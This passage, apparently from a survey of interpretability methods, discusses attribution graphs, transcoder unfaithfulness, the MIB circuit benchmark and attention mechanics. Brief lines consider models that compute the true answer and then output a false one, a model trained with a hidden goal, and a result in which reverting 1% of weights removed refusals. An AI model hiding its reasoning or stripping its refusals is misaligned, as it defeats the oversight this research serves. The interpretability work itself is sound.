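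They also measured fit more systematically, mostly on the 18-layer model, and two of the measures concern error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without stopping at an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit. It measures how much of each node's input comes from features or tokens, giving more weight to influential nodes.

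| Measure | Result for the largest cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 11.5% in the 18-layer model, 21.7% in Haiku |
| Replacement score, one representative prompt | 0.61 (0.37 with a separate transcoder per layer) |
| Completeness score, same prompt | 0.80 (0.78 with a separate transcoder per layer) |
| Rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on another and the effect of ablating it, 20 prompts | 0.72 |
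| Similarity in direction between the effects of a perturbation in the two models, one layer later | About 0.8 |

On the representative prompt, 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The correlation of 0.72 is high enough for the graphs to be useful in choosing which features to test. But the two models agree much less over several layers, especially on the size of the effects. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single link than for a long chain, which is a problem when the decisive step is far from the output.

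Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, and their published cases, which include rhyme planning and a model trained to have a hidden goal, come from the successes.

One failure involved a request to write malware, with some letters in the request scrambled. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Safety researchers may most want to examine unusual text like this.

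The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining a made-up answer may require explaining why those features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Attribution graphs don't need a counterfactual input in principle, but here, as with information flow routes, researchers had to compare prompts to find the relevant components.

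### The gap left by frozen attention

Like attention rollout and information flow routes, attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attended where it did. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

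Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before softmax, a head's attention score depends on the product of two residual vectors, one on the query side (the position doing the attending) and one on the key side. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for bias and error

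Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of the features on the query and key sides, the v's are their vectors, and W_QK is the head's matrix for comparing positions. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream itself into features. They trained one for every layer so each edge crosses only one layer. The disadvantage is that effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and an edge may describe only the prompt being studied.

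In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted common aunt names instead. This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that other heads had been compensating, a form of self-repair.

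The method also helped explain how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The heads attended to the option where "correct answer" features were active, and moving those features to another option changed Haiku's choice. But error nodes hid much of how Haiku identified the correct option.

A third example concerned how Haiku answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?". Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads that responded when the color and the fruit matched, and another that responded when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the color of a banana and then compares it with "yellow". A search for where the model stores the true color before answering could therefore fail because the model never computes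 it as a separate step.

The pairs explain a head's score for one position, but softmax makes the attention to that position depend on the scores of other positions too. Researchers still have to inspect those positions by hand to see why the head did not attend to them.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports simplifying attention itself by training GPT-2 further to use fewer connections. Explaining 90% of an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. This makes the modified model easier to interpret, but not the original.

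OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, also replaced the attention heads with sparse features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, lets users generate attribution graphs with these features for Qwen3-1.7B and see which pairs of features directed each attention feature (*Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*). The team released the features in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B*.

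### Same output, different mechanism

A replacement with no error could still compute its outputs differently from the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrated this with a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, handling every number separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate the network on random lists, except that one repeated list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up about 5% of the training data.

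The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this particular list and outputs the whole answer, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. On the repeated list, the two networks give the same outputs. If the first number changes slightly, only the first output changes in the original network, but the memorized feature changes all three. A graph built from this transcoder would incorrectly show the original network detecting a familiar list.

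The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the same kind of table of rates of change that the J-lens uses. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians during training, the memorized feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. The experiments, which Olah describes as preliminary, show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in language models.

Olah also argues that a transcoder can't differ too much from the model's own computation, because it replaces only one step at a time. The argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can span many steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested one on a small network built by hand to compute a logical formula in two steps. The transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features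 worked as a lookup table and wrote the results of both steps directly.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of two layers gives a combined length of √2, so the penalty is at most about 1.4 times the penalty for writing to one layer. Using a second feature instead doubles the penalty. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer showed no such pattern. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because nobody fully knows GPT-2's true circuits.

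Such a shortcut could mislead someone looking for deception. If a model first computed the true answer and then replaced it with a false one, the graph might show the false answer coming straight from the prompt.

### Replications and newer transcoders

An independent test on GPT-2 small's known greater-than circuit gave mixed results. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The transcoder's token accuracy was 59%, and the method found relevant features without the hand-designed interventions of the original greater-than study. But one of the most influential features promoted years above 60 largely regardless of the starting year, and another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. The neurons in the original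 study made more consistent comparisons. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, which may explain why some of them were narrow.

The tools are now easier to obtain. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open-source library and applies it to GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Training one transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100s. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes images as well as text.

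Improvements in fit have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers instead of setting the same limit for each. On 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008.

Agreement can also be high on a narrow set of prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. The study concludes from this that poor transcoders can't explain its failure to find a certain circuit in that model. Olah's example weakens this inference, because a replacement can match the output and still leave out the mechanism.

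*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoder features with the original neurons. Across 13 open transcoders, some features were near copies of individual neurons, and these made up about half or more of feature activity in late layers. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original MLP's. The neuron-like features alone gave the same similarity, while the other features alone gave only about 0.05.

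Most of the other features also changed when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, and only about 22,000 of a million features reappeared. A simplified MLP that kept only its most active neurons and added a small learned correction reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Part of what transcoders learn may therefore improve reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

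Transcoders still separated some concepts that neurons did not. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured faithfulness only through Jacobians, not interventions, and their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. They recommend paying most attention to features that reappear after retraining and match the original block's computation. A "deception" feature that failed both tests would be weak evidence of where a model computes a lie.

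## How well the maps match causal tests

Researchers have mostly tested information-flow maps one at a time, on tasks of their own choosing. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller and colleagues used the same causal test to score information flow routes (IFR) and several methods that rely on activation patching. IFR did much worse than the best of these methods, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing connections at random. IFR was the only information-flow map in the comparison, so the result doesn't directly cover attention rollout, lenses or attribution graphs.

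### Tasks and models

MIB has four tasks. Indirect object identification (IOI) and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits were already popular with researchers. MCQA consists of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four lettered colors. ARC consists of grade-school science questions in an Easy and a Challenge set. Mueller and colleagues included MCQA and ARC because circuit researchers had rarely studied them, so nobody had tuned methods to them.

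The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each model is tested only on some tasks, because it makes little sense to look for the circuit behind a task that a model can't do. GPT-2 small, which gets 3% of the ARC questions right, is tested only on IOI.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual input. In arithmetic it has different numbers, and in the multiple-choice tasks it can have reordered options or different letters. For IOI, the published version of the benchmark paper specifies a prompt that repeats the other name, which reverses the right answer. Another version replaces the repeated name with a third name. The published version is more likely to be correct, because the scoring formula requires a right answer for the counterfactual prompt, and a prompt with three different names has none.

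### From faithfulness to circuit-model distance

To score a circuit, Mueller and colleagues give every connection outside it the activations from the counterfactual prompt. They then measure the logit difference, which is the logit for the original prompt's answer minus the logit for the counterfactual prompt's answer, and convert it to the faithfulness score f that Hanna and colleagues use. f is 0 when the circuit's logit difference equals that of a fully ablated model and 1 when it equals that of the full model. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −3 with everything ablated, and 0 for the circuit, then f is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so the circuit recovers half of the gap between the ablated and full models.

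A method can look good or bad depending on the size of circuit that a researcher picks. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. Here is a shortened example with four sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
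| Faithfulness f | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

CMD = 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.4)/2 + 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.1)/2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.16

A second measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the same curve, which is 0.74 here. Higher is better, so a circuit gains by favoring the right answer more strongly than the full model does. CMD penalizes exceeding the full model as much as falling short of it. This makes CMD the better measure for studying how the model reached its answer, including the components that worked against that answer.

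A useless ranking of edges would have a CMD of 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25) if f stayed at 0 for circuits with up to 50% of the edges, then rose linearly to 1 for the whole model. Random circuits in MIB score between 0.68 and 0.75.

### Information flow routes on the benchmark

The table gives the CMD scores from the version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML. The last column is for EAP-IG, the form of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over blends of the two prompts. This method had the best results overall.

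| Task | Model | Random circuits | IFR | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| MCQA | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
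| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

On IOI, IFR does best in GPT-2 small, where Ferrando and Voita first compared it with a known circuit, and gets steadily worse as the models get larger. Their original check was therefore a poor guide to how the method would do elsewhere. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because IFR's best result overall is on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, the largest model, and on MCQA it also does better in Llama-3.1 than in the two smaller models.

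Mueller and colleagues conclude that IFR is still significantly better than random circuits. IFR scores better than random in eight of the eleven rows, though by 0.06 or less in three of those, and worse in the remaining three rows.

IFR's CPR on IOI in Llama-3.1 is 0.09, which is worse than if it had just missed the circuit. If f were never negative, the step from 50% to 100% of the edges would alone contribute at least 0.25. So f must have been negative at some circuit sizes, where the circuit favored the counterfactual answer even more strongly than the fully ablated model did.

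Mueller and colleagues also scored the methods on a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. On IOI, IFR scored 0.75 for Gemma-2 and 0.89 for Llama-3.1, so both failures replicated. On ARC Challenge, its score improved from 0.76 on the public set to 0.53 on the private set, so the public result is not good evidence that IFR does worse than random on that task.

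On arithmetic, IFR's CPR of 0.89 was close to EAP-IG's 0.99 and well above the 0.55 of plain edge attribution patching. An information-flow map can sometimes find the connections that support an answer without counterfactual input, but nobody has a reliable way to predict when it will.

### A circuit known in advance

IFR does much better in a test where the correct circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to do IOI using a simplified circuit they had specified beforehand. They could then score each method's ranking of edges against that circuit, without ablating anything.

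The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching, average replacement values | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual replacement values | 0.73 |
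| EAP-IG, blending the inputs (as in the previous table) | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

IFR matches a method that outscored it on every task in the main benchmark. The comparison with exact patching is less informative because exact patching scored only 0.28, which means it tended to rank the true edges below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

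This is reasonable evidence that IFR can pick out the edges of a real circuit. But it comes from one tiny model that does one task, and most language models do far more computation unrelated to the task being studied. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between scores mean little.

### Does the scoring favor methods that use counterfactuals?

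MIB scores circuits by inserting activations from a counterfactual prompt. EAP-IG uses the same prompts to find its circuits, but IFR does not use them. A defender of IFR could therefore argue that the benchmark favors methods that resemble its scoring procedure.

There is some evidence that maps score better when the search that produces them resembles the evaluation. Plain edge attribution patching can replace activations with either counterfactual or average values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it scores 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages, where lower is better. On the planted circuit, where scoring doesn't involve ablation, averages do slightly better. Mueller and colleagues say they expected counterfactual values to do better on the main benchmark, partly because of this resemblance.

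This advantage could account for much of IFR's deficit in GPT-2 small, where its score of 0.42 is not far behind the 0.29. It can't account for the results in larger models, because edge attribution patching with average values doesn't use the counterfactual activations and still beat IFR in all eleven rows of the main table. On IOI in Llama-3.1, it scored 0.04 against IFR's 0.83.

That comparison isn't completely even, though. Attribution patching follows the gradient of the logit difference, so even with average values, its scores depend on which two answers the researcher is comparing. IFR gives the same scores whichever answers are compared, and this may explain its deficit more than its lack of interventions does.

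Using counterfactuals doesn't guarantee a good score either. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, exact edge patching scored 0.49. Attribution patching of individual neurons, which also uses counterfactual activations, scored 0.69 on ARC Easy in Llama-3.1, slightly worse than IFR. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor results of such methods to how MIB measures size. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly.

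The MIB benchmark's test is closer to the task of finding a lie than IFR's own definition of importance is, although it is fair to say in IFR's defense that it wasn't designed for this test. IFR traces everything that contributed to one prediction, while a circuit in MIB has to explain the difference between two kinds of prompt across a whole dataset. For example, a head that merges the fragments of a word contributes to nearly every prediction, but it wastes space in a small circuit for IOI. Someone looking for a lie wants to know why the model gave the false answer instead of the true one, which is also a question about a difference.

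MIB measures completeness only on the planted circuit. Elsewhere, a circuit can score well while leaving out backup components that would take over if the main ones failed.

### Finding a variable inside a component

Even a correct circuit doesn't show what its components represent. MIB's second track tests whether researchers can find a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition problem.

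Adding 17 + 25 carries a 1 from the units to the tens, while adding 30 + 47 carries nothing. If certain features of the activations hold the carry, then copying them from a run on the second sum into a run on the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts, including swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

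The best method, distributed alignment search, learns directions in activation space by training on the swaps. On MCQA, it scored 91% to 100% at finding the position of the right option, at the best layer of each model. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, it reached only 69% in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture. The natural way to describe a task may therefore not match what a model computes, even when the task is this simple.

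The track also tested features from sparse autoencoders, which did no better than the plain entries of the activation vector. For the option's position on MCQA, the features averaged 51% in Gemma-2 and 58% in Llama-3.1, compared with 63% and 66% for the plain entries. This is a reason for caution about attribution graphs, which also rely on learned sparse features. However, most published graphs use transcoders, which the benchmark did not test.

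For IOI, the results support the earlier account of the S-Inhibition Heads. Mueller and colleagues matched whole heads to variables, and the best match assigned the repeated name's position to three of the four heads and its identity to the fourth.

### The 2025 shared task and the leaderboard

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. All of them built on attribution patching or ablation, so none was an improved version of IFR.

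Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three kinds of edge attribution patching, and in one version added a method that learns which edges to prune. The combination had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43. Nikankin and colleagues found that an edge could seem to support the right answer in some samples of the data and oppose it in others. They recalculated the scores on many resamples and discarded the edges whose scores kept changing sign. Their circuits had a CMD of 0.08 or less on most tasks, but did worse than EAP-IG on MCQA in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure.

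The third entry evaluated whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report that it recovered the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Its CMD there was 0.02, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 it was 0.57, not far below the random score of 0.72. So IFR isn't the only method that worked in GPT-2 small but not in a newer model, and methods that intervene on the model can have the same problem.

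A later method now leads the public leaderboard by a wide margin. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a score for every component by trial and error. At each training step they:

1. pick a random number k, the size of circuit to try;
2. turn the scores into a soft mask that keeps about k components and blends the others with their counterfactual activations;
3. adjust the scores so that the model holds on to its original answer.

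Because k changes at every step, the result is a single ranking that has to work at all sizes. Its average CPR is 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. The circuits that scored 5.6 prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose that answer. Arora and colleagues criticize CPR for having no upper limit, since a huge value at one size can make up for poor values at others. They also point out that it gives most weight to large circuits and that a random ranking scores about 0.25.

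CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges make up half of the range of sizes it covers, while those with less than 1% make up less than a hundredth. In GPT-2 small, 1% is already about 320 edges, more than most people would want to inspect by hand. We can therefore learn little from IFR's totals about its smallest circuits, which matter most to someone using IFR to locate a computation.

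Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness, which spaces circuit sizes logarithmically and counts how often a circuit still ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one. Their own method also does well on this measure, but they didn't rescore IFR with it.

The method was also applied to weights instead of activations, to find which changes during fine-tuning made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse requests. Returning 1% of the weights to their earlier values was enough to remove refusals while keeping the model's other abilities. This is a causal result about a safety-relevant behavior, but 1% is about 80 million weights.

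### Predicting ablation effects in general text

Observation can predict quite well how much a component matters overall when it is ablated. Chen and colleagues tested this with UNPACK's scores for the connections between components. For a connection into an attention head, the score depends on how much the earlier component's output varies the head's attention scores across positions, because adding the same amount at every position would not change where the head attends. For a connection into an MLP block, the score is the size of the earlier component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

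The researchers used 1,000 sentences to add up each component's scores across all the later attention heads and, separately, across all the later MLP blocks. For the causal test, they then subtracted the component's output from the input of either the later attention heads or the later MLP blocks, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

The causal test in Pythia-6.9B consisted of 156 knockouts. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between a component's map score and the damage from knocking it out was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP blocks. Across models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

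These results are much better than IFR's on MIB, but the two methods were tested differently. Chen and colleagues measured damage to the prediction of text in general. A component that writes large vectors everywhere would score highly, and removing it would do a lot of damage, even if it had no part in a particular behavior. The correlations are good evidence that a map can identify components the model relies on heavily, but much weaker evidence that it can find the ones responsible for a specific answer.

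On IOI, Chen and colleagues had to compare the original prompts with controls that had no repeated name to tell components in the known circuit from those outside it. They recorded how often each component appeared as an input to the connections they were tracing. Components in the circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls in layers 2 to 6, and about 15 points less often in layers 7 and 8. The strongest components outside the circuit fell by at most 19 points. The comparison therefore separated the two groups clearly in the earlier layers, but hardly at all in layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-Inhibition Heads.

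### Using a map as a shortlist

A score that takes little compute doesn't have to match the causal results exactly if researchers use it only to decide what to test. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tried this on Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads. They gave the model prompts containing a mix of 200 Bs and Cs and asked it to choose between two unrelated words, "various" and "successful". Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference, and the researchers looked for the heads responsible.

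They first ranked the heads by direct logit attribution, using the change in each head's direct contribution between the two counts. They kept the top 192, intervened on each of these separately to reduce the list to 48, and then built up a set of at most 12 by testing heads together. The number of heads they needed depended on the order of the symbols:

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Share of the effect removed by ablating them |
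|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% |

Random sets of the same size from the same layers removed only 2% to 7%. Selecting heads jointly also worked better for all four orders than ranking them by their individual patching effects.

Ablating the selected heads also reduced accuracy on ordinary-language prompts. Li and colleagues wrote sets of sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked the model whether more reports supported one state than the other. They had chosen eight heads using only symbol prompts with yes/no answers. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads.

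This supports using a map as a first filter, but attribution eliminated only half of the heads, and interventions were needed to narrow down the rest. The study doesn't show that a much shorter list based on attribution alone would have included the right heads.

Li and colleagues also worked out when attribution should predict the result of an intervention. If F is the total change in the selected heads' direct contributions, and N is the part of the effect that ablating them removes, then

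|N − F| ≤ ε

where ε is a limit on everything that direct attribution leaves out, such as the final rescaling of the residual stream and the reactions of later components. The inequality follows almost immediately from the definition of ε, and nothing guarantees that ε is small. Its practical use is as a warning about weak effects. With all the Bs first, the whole effect was only 0.239 logits, so an error of 0.1 would be 42% of it. With all the Cs first, the effect was 1.965 logits, and the same error would be about 5%.

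## Why the maps and the interventions disagree

Information flow routes (IFR) can give a high score to a component that has no effect on the answer, and a zero score to a component that does affect it. This probably contributed to the method's poor results on the causal benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Some mismatches come from flaws in the score, which a better map can fix. In other cases, the map and the intervention measure different things, and both results are correct.

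### Size is not use

The earlier example of IFR's scoring had three vectors, (4, 0), (0, 3) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 3). Suppose that the rest of the model reads only the first entry of this sum, so the output is 3. Removing one vector at a time gives these results:

| Vector removed | IFR importance | Output without it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.6 | 3 (no change) |
| (4, 0) | 0.4 | −1 |
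| (−1, 0) | 0 | 4 |

IFR ranks (0, 3) highest because it supplies the whole second entry of the sum, but the model never reads that entry.

In real models, small contributions can matter a lot. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, removed selected parts of the residual stream while small language models did the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The stream's length and direction stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity close to 0.99, but task performance changed substantially. Removing random parts had a much weaker effect. A score based on closeness to the sum would be very low for parts this small.

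Comparing maps of two prompts removes an unused vector only if it is the same in both. In this simple example, a better score is the dot product of each vector with (1, 0), the only direction that affects the output. This gives 4 for (4, 0), 0 for (0, 3) and −1 for (−1, 0), which is how much each vector adds to the output. Direct logit attribution does this for a model's final layer, but researchers have to estimate indirect effects from gradients or measure them by intervening.

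### Suppression

The vector (−1, 0) lowers the output, since removing it raises the output from 3 to 4. Its proximity would be −1, but IFR replaces negative values with zero, so it gets the same score as a component that wrote nothing.

The formula also shows when this happens in general. If no entry of a vector z overshoots the matching entry of the sum y, then

proximity(z, y) = max(Σᵢ sign(yᵢ) · zᵢ, 0)

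A vector therefore scores zero whenever it shrinks the entries of the sum by more in total than it enlarges them.

The two Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a documented case of suppression. Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a name. After reversing the sign of that output, they found the name among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. IFR can't give these heads a negative score, so its map wouldn't show that they suppress the right answer.

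Signed scores, which direct logit attribution and attribution graphs provide, reveal suppression. Interventions do too, provided that researchers keep components whose removal improves the answer as well as those whose removal harms it. Subtracting one map from another doesn't reveal a suppressing component that scores zero in both, and neither does dividing the component into smaller parts if the scores are still clipped. A search for deception needs signed scores or interventions because a model could produce a false answer by suppressing the true one.

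### Redirecting another head

Because IFR treats attention weights as fixed, a component can control the answer completely without getting any credit for doing so.

Suppose a head at the final "to" gives "Mary" and "John" a score of 2 each before softmax, and gives every other token a much lower score. Each name then gets half of the attention. Suppose also that the head raises each name's logit by 5 times the attention on that name. The two names get equal boosts, so the logit difference is zero. If an earlier component writes a vector at "to" that lowers the score for "John" from 2 to 0, the attention becomes 0.88 on "Mary" and 0.12 on "John", and the logit difference becomes 5 × (0.88 − 0.12) = 3.8.

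The earlier component's vector adds nothing to either name's logit, but removing it takes the logit difference from 3.8 back to zero. If an analyst holds the attention weights at 0.88 and 0.12, removing the vector appears to change nothing. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit also work mainly by changing attention weights.

The size of this blind spot probably depends on the task. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a whole internal state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights stayed fixed, so most of the effect did not depend on redirecting attention, unlike in IOI.

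Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, traces why a head attended where it did. (ACC stands for attention-causal communication.) It works on one attention link at a time, such as a Name Mover Head attending from "to" to "Mary":

1. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Split each output again along the directions that the head uses to compare positions, which come from a singular value decomposition of its query–key matrix. Each pairing of a component with a direction is a candidate signal.
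3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight on "Mary".
4. Remove candidates from the highest estimate down, recalculating the attention each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the link.
5. Do the same on the side of the tokens that the head could attend to, then trace the attention links of the heads that wrote the signals.

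The estimate in step 3 averages gradients, as EAP-IG does:

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ pₛ(t) · (cᵢₛ − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ pⱼ(t)) dt

Here cᵢⱼ is the amount that candidate i adds to the score of position j, s is the position of "Mary", and pⱼ(t) is the attention on position j when all the scores are multiplied by t. A candidate that adds the same amount to every position's score correctly gets an estimate of zero.

For IOI, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to. At the 14th token this is about 0.18, while the Name Movers' attention to the right name averages 0.59. ACC++ calculates all the removals from stored activations, so it needs only one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt.

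The method shows that head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, receives different signals depending on the order of the names, which the attention weights alone would not reveal. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". A head in layer 8 writes the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the correct name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, the signals are more general cues about repetition and parallel structure.

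These labels are only suggestive, because language models both wrote and judged them. A statistical test checked whether each label fit the contexts where its signal was strong better than it fit random contexts. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed, compared with only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The circuits are much smaller than those from the earlier version of the method. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

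ACC++ is a finer map that fixes much of the problem, but it explains where heads attend, not why the model gives its answer. Removing enough signals to stop a head attending to "Mary" doesn't show that the model would stop answering "Mary". Another head could take over, so the separate ablations that measure IOI performance matter. The method also stops at MLP blocks, since it can find that a block wrote a signal but not what led the block to write it.

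Comparing two IFR maps can show that a head attended to different tokens on the two prompts, but not which component caused the change. Path patching into the head's queries tests this directly. Attribution patching is less reliable because gradients can miss large shifts in attention. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score behind it changes by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. IFR and attribution patching could then both give a low score to a component that matters. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) mentions a partial remedy called Guided-AP, which uses a few exact patching measurements to learn the typical errors and correct the other estimates.

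### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from many positions, whether or not its content is relevant. The first token in a text is the usual example. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that sinks have unusually small value vectors, the vectors a head takes from each position. A head can therefore attend to a sink and produce almost no output.

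Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink with an empty value vector works like a volume control:

head output ≈ (1 − a_sink) × (weighted mix of the other tokens)

Here a_sink is the attention on the sink, and the weights in the mix sum to one. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, its output is a tenth of the size it would otherwise be.

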